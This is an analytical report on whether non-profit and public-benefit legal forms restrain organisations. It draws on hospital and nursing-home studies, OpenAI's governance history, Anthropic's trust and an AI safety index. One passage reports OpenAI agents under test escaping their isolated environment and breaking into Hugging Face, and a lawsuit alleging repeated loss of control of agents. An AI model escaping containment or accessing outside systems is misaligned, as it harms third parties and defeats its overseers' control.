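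Some scholars reject the theory altogether. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to compare what non-profit and for-profit managers personally gain by cheating, and finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy. The theory allows for that finding, because its prediction depends on how large *d* and *g* are.

### Hospitals

*Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) used a change in California's hospital payments to test whether non-profits care less about money. From 1990, the state paid extra to hospitals where at least 25% of costs went on uninsured patients and those covered by Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain $3 million by attracting a few more of these patients. Duggan compared how 397 hospitals with different types of owner responded.

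Duggan found no significant difference between how non-profit and for-profit hospitals responded to the programme, which had made Medicaid patients profitable. If the non-distribution constraint made non-profits less interested in money, they should have responded less. Both kinds of private hospital competed for Medicaid patients and left the uninsured to public hospitals. Public hospitals' share of Medicaid patients fell from 42% to 29% within five years, while their share of uninsured patients rose from 38% to 48%.

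Private non-profit and for-profit hospitals also used the money similarly. For every $100 received, non-profits' net worth rose by $85 and for-profits' by $100, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the money went into financial assets, and neither group spent noticeably more on care. Duggan concluded that the people running non-profit hospitals were no more altruistic than those running for-profit ones.

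That conclusion is a little strong. A non-profit that saves a windfall may spend it on patients later, whereas a company's owners can take the money out. Duggan also measured how hospitals pursued a visible opportunity, while Hansmann's theory concerns cost-cutting that buyers cannot see. For a race, though, the response to a large, visible prize matters most.

Horwitz (2005), in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, did find differences in which of more than 30 services urban hospitals offered between 1988 and 2000. The figures below adjust for factors such as hospital size and the surrounding population.

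| Share of hospitals offering the service | For-profit | Non-profit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery (profitable), average | 40.9% | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Psychiatric emergency care (unprofitable), average | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Home health care, 1988 | 17.5% | 40.9% | 38.1% |
| Home health care, 1996 | 60.9% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Home health care, change from 1997 to 2000 | −37.5 points | −7.7 points | −1.5 points |

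Home health care is the most revealing case because its profitability changed. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, paid generously for it until a 1997 law cut the rates. For-profit hospitals were quick to add the service when it paid well and quick to drop it after the cut, while non-profits moved in the same direction but much less. Horwitz also checked whether the cost of raising capital could explain the differences between hospitals. Neither type consistently led in buying expensive machines, so Horwitz thinks different aims are a better explanation.

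Horwitz and Austin Nichols later found a similar pattern in about 2,500 urban hospitals between 2004 and 2019. As Healthcare Dive reported, non-profits were 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and government hospitals were 9 points more likely. The study could not show which type of hospital offered the better mix of services, according to Medical Economics.

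Non-profits may have held back over home health care but not over California's payments because of the size of the reward. Revenue rose by 45% at hospitals that qualified in the programme's first year, which may have been enough to outweigh a modest difference in aims. If so, non-profit status restrains organisations least when the financial reward is largest.

### Nursing homes

Nursing homes fit Hansmann's theory better than hospitals do, because many residents are too frail to complain or move. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes a meta-analysis of 82 studies comparing ownership and quality. Every statistically significant measure favoured non-profits in 40 of the studies and for-profits in three. Non-profit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff and 9% fewer residents with pressure ulcers.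 They also had fewer regulatory violations and used physical restraints less, but those differences could be due to chance.

Residents of for-profit nursing homes might do worse simply because they were sicker to begin with. Two American studies covering almost 14,000 homes addressed this by using the fact that people tend to choose a home nearby. Whether the nearest home is a non-profit is largely a matter of luck, so residents could be compared almost as if they were assigned to homes at random. Residents of for-profit homes went to hospital more often, and one of the studies also found that they had more pain and poorer mobility.

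Price may account for part of the gap. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) found that for-profit homes provided lower quality in five of six categories but charged about 10% less. Some families may have knowingly chosen a cheaper, plainer service, rather than paying for care they didn't receive.

The incentive to make profits can also vary greatly within one legal form. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines private-equity buyouts of 1,674 American nursing homes. Private-equity firms typically borrow heavily to buy businesses and aim for quick returns. All the homes in the study were for-profit, so the buyouts changed how hard the owners pursued profit but not the homes' legal form.

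Deaths rose by about 2% at nursing homes bought by private-equity firms, according to a simple before-and-after comparison with other homes. But the new owners also took in healthier patients, which hid some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this using patients' distance from each home, and found that going to a private-equity home raised the risk of dying during the stay or the following 90 days by 11%. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The effects varied, and some patients may have benefited. An AI developer's investors and debts may likewise matter as much as its legal form.

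### Conversions, foundation owners and PBCs

Following an organisation as it changes form avoids some of the problems of comparing different organisations. Ronald and colleagues cite research from the United States and Sweden in which some measures of quality declined after nursing homes became for-profit. Homes that moved the other way generally improved, but they had started improving before the change, so new managers or better finances may have caused both the improvement and the conversion.

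The evidence on hospitals mostly concerns public hospitals that became private, so it cannot isolate the effect of giving up non-profit status. In *The Impact of Privatization*, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues examined 258 public hospitals that passed into private control between 2000 and 2018. The hospitals' finances improved, but they admitted 8.5% fewer patients and cut full-time staff by 8%, according to SIEPR's *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*. Horwitz notes that hospitals switching from non-profit to for-profit are typically failing. A successful AI non-profit would be converting for nearly the opposite reason, so even a good study of hospital conversions might be a poor guide to what it would do.

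Some foundations own companies outright or control them through special shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, holds most of the votes in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Such a foundation can protect a company from takeover and wait longer for returns, but it also wants profits, because dividends pay for its grants. Foundation control has not stopped Novo Nordisk from competing hard with Eli Lilly to sell weight-loss drugs. A foundation that wanted an AI company to hold back would have to use its votes to bring that about.

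Public benefit corporations (PBCs) lack even the non-distribution constraint, since their shareholders may take all the profit. In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, Jones describes the form as an expression of faith that investors will give up some unspecified amount of profit for the public good, so long as the company's survival is not at stake. Only large shareholders can enforce the public purpose, so much depends on investors' willingness to do this. There are no studies of PBCs like those of hospitals and nursing homes to show whether the form changes conduct, and Delaware's light reporting rules make such studies hard to produce. Founders who choose the form may also be more public-spirited to begin with, so a simple comparison with ordinary companies would not show whether the form itself made a difference.

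Jones doubts that the good intentions will last when capital becomes scarce. A developer in a race is likely to believe its survival is at stake much of the time, and that is when Jones expects investors to stop making sacrifices.

### Why non-profits come to resemble their competitors

Non-profit hospitals behave more like for-profit ones when more of the hospitals around them are for-profit. Horwitz compared areas where for-profit hospitals had at least 20% of admissions with areas where they had less. Non-profits in the first group were 5.4 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery. Between 1994 and 2000 they were also 7.1 points less likely to offer psychiatric emergency care, although there had been little difference before 1994. Horwitz also cites Silverman and Skinner, who found that non-profits in heavily for-profit markets exaggerated how ill their patients were to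 claim higher payments about as often as for-profits did.

Lost revenue is one explanation for why non-profit hospitals become more like nearby for-profit ones. A non-profit hospital may use the profits from heart surgery to fund its psychiatric emergency unit. If a for-profit hospital opens nearby and takes the heart patients, the non-profit must either win them back or cut the unit, and both responses make it more like its competitor. Horwitz and Nichols (2011), in *Rural Hospital Ownership*, raise this possibility but note that some markets might favour commercial behaviour by all hospitals, whatever their ownership. Horwitz's earlier study found that the differences between ownership types largely remained after allowing for local conditions, which suggests that neighbouring hospitals have an influence. The study did not establish whether non-profits were responding to competition or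 copying what worked.

An extension of Glaeser and Shleifer's model gives another reason to expect convergence. In it, each additional perquisite is worth less to the founder than the last. Donations then improve quality, because a founder who already has plenty of perquisites gains little by skimping on it. By the same logic, a non-profit that is losing money to its rivals should value each dollar more, so *d* rises towards 1 and its choices approach those of a for-profit firm, even though the legal constraint is unchanged.

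Public and non-profit providers can also influence for-profit ones. Ronald and colleagues report that where public and non-profit nursing homes dominate, quality is generally better throughout the region, including in the for-profit homes. They suggest that the public sector may raise the standard that every home has to meet. A single non-profit among several for-profit AI developers would face more pressure from its rivals than it could put on them.

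### What carries over to AI

Hansmann's argument applies to AI at least as well as to nursing homes, because buyers struggle to judge how safe an AI model is.

Raising capital is a much bigger obstacle for non-profits in AI than for non-profit hospitals. Horwitz found no clear sign that access to capital determined which hospitals bought expensive equipment, but that equipment was a scanner costing about $1.5 million. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars, and a non-profit cannot raise them by selling shares. Jones recounts how even non-profit hospitals eventually needed private money, which led the American tax authorities in 1998 to accept joint ventures between charities and investors. OpenAI later relied on the same kind of arrangement. Investors who supply most of the money can then press for returns even if the charity keeps formal control.

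Hospitals also do not compete in a winner-take-all market. When home health care became lucrative, the share of hospitals offering it rose over eight years by about 11 percentage points among non-profits and 43 among for-profits, but the slower hospitals could still treat other patients. If the first developer to build very powerful AI takes most of the market, a non-profit that responds this slowly may not get another chance. The risk of being shut out gives its managers a reason to hurry even if they will never receive a dividend.

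The final difference is that AI may harm people who neither buy nor sell it, which Oudin and Groza (2024) call "potentially extreme negative externalities" in *The Governance of AI Companies*. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a selfish founder chooses non-profit status because buyers pay more for the quality it protects. But buyers will pay little for precautions that mainly protect strangers. If buyers in the first example deducted nothing for missing quality, the founder would get 0.68 from a for-profit firm and 0.26 from a non-profit.

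A founder who chose non-profit status anyway would still provide a quality of 0.8, because *b*/*d* does not depend on what buyers will pay. But this holds only if *b* includes concern for strangers. If the founder worried only about a bad reputation among customers, *b* might be 0.05 for this kind of safety, and non-profit status would raise the level of care from 0.05 to 0.1.

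## What happened to non-profit control at OpenAI?

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that began as a charity. It has changed its legal form twice since 2015, while its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity has stayed broadly the same. Lawsuits have made public the founders' private emails and the directors' sworn testimony, so the pressures behind each change are unusually easy to trace, although we cannot generalise about the effects of legal form from one company.

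### A non-profit to rival Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a non-profit that would hold the technology on the world's behalf. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange, along with other messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's responses to it.

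OpenAI (2015) said publicly that researchers with no financial obligations could focus on benefiting people, and that the world would need a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Privately, the founders also feared that one company would control advanced AI. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won. Two months later, he said the reason for creating OpenAI was to keep AI out of the control of any single company or person.

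Altman wanted OpenAI's researchers to have shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that they could get rich without their wealth depending on what they built. He also planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity.

None of this made the founders less keen to win. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits huge counter-offers and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Musk soon urged his colleagues to pay whatever it took, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". The founders already felt plenty of what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity before OpenAI had any investors.

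### From donations to capped profit

The founding donors pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else (Fortune, 2024). By 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails*, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive. He left in February 2018, and that December he emailed the others that even several hundred million dollars would be too little and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it" (quoted in Entrepreneur). OpenAI published these messages to defend itself against Musk, so the selection is not neutral, but nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI was short of money.

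OpenAI's 2018 charter contained the same tension. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI, and warned of a late race that left no time for precautions. But it also committed to staying at the front of the field, reasoning that an organisation that lagged behind would have little influence over how AGI turned out.

The capped-profit company followed in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, that it had decided to scale up much faster than planned, and that this would take billions of dollars. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set a lower cap for later investors. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests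 might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the charter came first, even if they lost their entire financial stake.

These protections were strong on paper. But the company now paid its staff partly in stakes that rose in value as the company did, a link Altman had wanted to avoid in 2015.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the non-profit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their legal right to do this was never in serious doubt.

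Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, which trained its models on Microsoft's computers. Other investors pressed for Altman's return. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their holdings at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned in under a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

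The directors had the legal power to hold out, but they could not make the staff stay. If they had held out, they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while the people who left carried on the same work at Microsoft, a company with no charitable mission. Holding out might have ended OpenAI without slowing the race.

This was an imperfect test of whether a non-profit board can slow a developer down. The directors complained about honesty and did not order a delay to any model, and staff might have followed a popular leader even out of a charity in which they had no financial stake. Still, legal control gave the board little power once the staff and the main supplier of computing power refused to accept its decision.

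### The plan to end non-profit control

Investors then began to tie their funding to a change in OpenAI's organisational form. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation, on terms that would convert the investment into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, later reserved the right to reduce a much larger investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

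Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the non-profit would become a shareholder that paid for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the change, said in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the non-profit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

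Two state attorneys general were an obstacle to OpenAI's recapitalization. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets, ran his own investigation.

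In May 2025 OpenAI gave way and announced that the non-profit would stay in control, crediting discussions with both attorneys general and with civic leaders (OpenAI, 2025). But ten days later it wrote to Bonta rejecting a petition from non-profits, labour leaders and foundations as full of "serious misconceptions" (OpenAI, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

OpenAI removed the profit caps anyway. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that meeting demand would require hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually require trillions.

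Altman's argument about the caps is a little odd. In a crowded market, few investors will earn anything like 100 times their money, so a cap that high would cost them little. It matters most if one company wins nearly everything, which he thought had become less likely. Competition may be a simpler explanation for the change, because investors who disliked a cap could now back a rival without one.

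### What the Foundation controls

The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a PBC. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the result.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The non-profit's board | The company's own board | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints |
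| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never; at best, directors balance the two | In decisions on safety and security |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Not capped | Not capped |
| The non-profit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Who governs AGI | The non-profit | The company | The company, subject to the Foundation's powers over safety |

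According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which only it holds, since a 26% stake would not normally bring control.

Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors while the Foundation holds the Class N shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business, or create other shares with a vote on directors. Bracy points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company's board.

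Shareholders cannot appoint directors, but by a two-thirds vote they can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could use this power to remove directors who take the mission too seriously. That would be difficult, because if each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against, about nine in ten of the other shares would have to support the removal. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

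The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's control more. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. When they act for the Foundation, they owe their loyalty to the mission, but as directors of the company they must usually weigh shareholders' interests too. OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means that most of the people who could dismiss the company's directors are company directors themselves. The agreement with California deals with this by requiring yearly training on the two sets of duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to give.

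When making decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests, whereas ordinary public benefit corporation law tells directors to balance the two. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right of approval over what the company does in this area. It can stop a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but is not a member of the board.

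How much the rule covers depends largely on what counts as "safety and security", and OpenAI has published neither a definition nor the contract. The rule plainly covers a decision to release a model, but it might not cover a decision to double the computing power for the next training run.

The agreement also gives California's attorney general regular meetings with the company's leaders and 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes would go to a San Francisco court, which can enforce these promises. However, rival developers can see very little of the information they would need to check whether the promises are being kept.

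The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company it oversees. It will receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would mean a value of roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain warns that this could give the Foundation a reason to favour speed. However, the non-profit had a similar incentive under the old structure. It held 2% of the company and was entitled to all profit above the caps, so it stood to gain most if the company became enormously profitable.

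### What the court decided in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He had given the charity $38 million, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case.

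Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so the outcome depended on when that period began. OpenAI argued that his donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. According to Daily Journal, Musk replied that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment from Microsoft led OpenAI to remove the profit caps. The jury did not accept this. His claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach failed with the main claim, and a claim for restitution was also out of time, as *Jury verdict musk v altman openai trial* (2026) explains.

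The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, or whether the 2019 company or the 2025 recapitalisation was consistent with that purpose. Musk's lawyers reserved the right to appeal. Tom's Hardware reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had settled a question of fact. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not stop them from enforcing their own agreements.

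### The first year under the new controls

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, when the recapitalisation closed, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony at the trial provided some. He said that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not pushed back.

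Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that outsiders knew little about when and why the committee had acted. A two-week delay to finish a test is very different from a six-month delay to repair a dangerous model. The public learned of the delays only because Kolter testified in a lawsuit, far too late for a rival to have slowed down in response.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed testing three days later. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether the safety committee knew of the earlier warning signs.

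The committee's best-known power, to halt releases, did not apply here because OpenAI had not released the models. Its remit also covers development, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization", although it has the power to halt the company's releases.

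In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. Because he is only an observer on the company's board, his appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves the Foundation alone. He also seems independent in his views, having warned that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation presented this independence as an advantage, saying its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

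A year after the agreement, campaigners published *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent, and suggested that the appointment was a public relations move. It also criticised a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held shares. Such conflicts matter because directors who have invested in OpenAI's suppliers gain when it expands, regardless of their stake in OpenAI itself.

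OpenAI dropped safety wording from the description of its mission in its tax filings. Gioino (2026) reported this as a change to the mission statement, and campaigners have charged that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. However, the agreement with California preserved the mission in the non-profit's founding certificate, and Not For Private Gain found no change to it since the restructuring.

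On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed Bonta's investigation. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that had followed the attack.

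Bonta brought the case under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which also apply to ordinary companies, so he could have brought much the same case if OpenAI had never been a charity.

### Did the form slow OpenAI, or did the need for capital change the form?

The main evidence that OpenAI's non-profit form mattered comes from 2025. Because OpenAI was a charity, two state officials could block a plan that its management and investors wanted. The officials kept profit out of the company's safety decisions, at least on paper, and preserved a committee that has delayed at least two models. Alphabet's investors have never faced anything comparable. Some earlier evidence comes from February 2019, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit and held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full version nine months later.

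The non-profit form probably also slowed OpenAI in its first years by keeping it short of money. But the founders saw this as a defect and began to correct it within two years.

The case that capital came first rests on the order of events. The founders concluded that they needed billions, and the capped-profit company followed. Investors made their funding conditional on a restructuring, and the recapitalisation followed. Investors had no claim on profits at first, then a capped claim, and now an unlimited one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once excluded AGI, but no longer do. Two months after the recapitalisation, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, as The Fletcher School notes. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, roughly 900 times what it had raised in donations. OpenAI is a strong example of the temptation to convert in Glaeser and Shleifer's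 model.

Even when its legal powers were strongest, the non-profit's board did little to slow the company. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 intensified competition in AI more than any other event. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats a year later, has said the board learned of the release from Twitter.

The second reading fits the evidence better. OpenAI needed capital before both changes of form, and the known delays are few and mostly unexplained. But investors did not get everything they asked for in 2025. They would have accepted a company with no non-profit control, and charity law is the main reason they did not get one. If the safety committee ever stops a release that the company badly wants, that will be because OpenAI started as a charity.

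Both readings may also overstate how much non-profit status restrained OpenAI in the first place. The founders wanted to reach AGI before Google, and non-profit status helped them compete. Musk thought the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talented people. On launch day Altman told him that the recruits were shrugging off DeepMind's offers and saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The choice of a non-profit in 2015 may have sped up the race by making it possible to recruit a team that could challenge Google, just as adding a competitor speeds up the race in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

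## Do AI developers with different legal forms behave differently?

OpenAI's rivals offer a rough comparison, since its own history cannot show how it would have behaved as an ordinary company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a trust that appoints some of its directors. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are ordinary companies or parts of them, though DeepMind once tried to adopt a different legal form, and SpaceXAI was briefly a PBC when it was called xAI.

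### DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders thought that no single company should control very powerful AI, and they negotiated for years for an independent legal structure. At one point they proposed a form that non-profits use. Google ended the talks in 2021, as The Wall Street Journal reported that May. DeepMind relied on Google for money and computing power, so it had little to bargain with.

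Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a PBC. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, and the change drew little attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025. xAI had barely begun releasing models when it changed form, so comparing its conduct before and after would reveal little. But the episode shows how easily a controlling owner can drop PBC status. xAI is now a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026.

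Meta has always been an ordinary company, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who raised such issues at its annual meetings. Some of Meta's shareholders thus wanted more caution than its managers did, whereas many schemes for protecting a company's mission are designed for shareholders who want less.

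### How much power Anthropic's trust has

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five trustees. Anthropic says their backgrounds are in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One of them, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026 (NDTV Profit, *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*). The trust owns a single "Class T" share, which pays nothing and has no vote on most matters but lets the trustees choose directors.

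According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three of the board's seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. News reports usually give a simpler account, crediting the trust with four of the seven seats.

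Suppose the trustees wanted to delay a model and the whole board disagreed. They could replace their own three directors, but they would still need a fourth vote. They could not replace the seventh director unless the committee agreed, and only the board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

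The trust can also be changed or overruled. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers described three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, which the designers called a failsafe for investors. The size of that majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described an investor supermajority's power to end the trust as the main difference from OpenAI's foundation.

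Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 gave the founders much more power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through "Class E" shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely by how much stock each employee has pledged to charity. This gives more votes to the employees who have given up the most money, whether or not they want to develop AI slowly.

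The founders keep their majority until about three years after the number of them still at the company falls below three. The trust will have far more influence after that, but Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the point when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the most important decisions about racing will be made before the trust gains that influence. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look like a group meant to provide good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

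Anthropic's structure protects the company very well from outside investors but only modestly from its founders. The founders own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave them about $30 billion of that stake.

### What Anthropic told investors

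In its registration statement, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Anthropic expects to pay no dividends in the foreseeable future.

Anthropic also told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve its "Company Purpose", a phrase that the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 times. Companies include such warnings in a prospectus largely to protect themselves from lawsuits. Shareholders will struggle to claim they were not warned, whether Anthropic holds back a model or releases one too early. The filing makes it legally safer for Anthropic to hold back a model but does not commit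 it to doing so.

Mowshowitz reads the business plan in Anthropic's IPO filing as depending on AI that helps build its own successors, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but Mowshowitz found that it would pace development only if the rest of the industry did too.

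Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's public purpose might lead some investors to discount the stock. No discount was obvious when Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at about $97. Investors may have thought that caution would be good for business, or they may have expected little caution. The share price is consistent with both explanations, and nobody knows what an otherwise identical ordinary company would have fetched.

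### How the AI Safety Index ranks them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest regular comparison of the companies' safety practices. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, used public documents and a survey of the companies to gather evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas covering 37 indicators, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0. The table shows the results from the July edition for the five developers compared here.

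| Developer | Legal form | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ (2.66) | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | PBC under a foundation | C (2.28) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of an ordinary company | C (2.01) | C− | C+ |
| Meta | Ordinary company | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Unit of an ordinary company; PBC until 2024 | F (0.65) | F | D− |

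Although the companies with special forms seem at first sight to do better, ordinary companies differ from one another much more than the best of them differs from OpenAI. Google DeepMind is 0.69 points ahead of Meta and 1.36 ahead of xAI, while the gap between it and OpenAI is only 0.27 points.

Legal form also directly affects the governance grades, because company structure is one of the four indicators in that area. Anthropic's B therefore cannot show that its structure improves its conduct. The risk assessment grades are a better basis for comparison, since the experts were supposed to judge the tests that companies had carried out, not their stated commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment.

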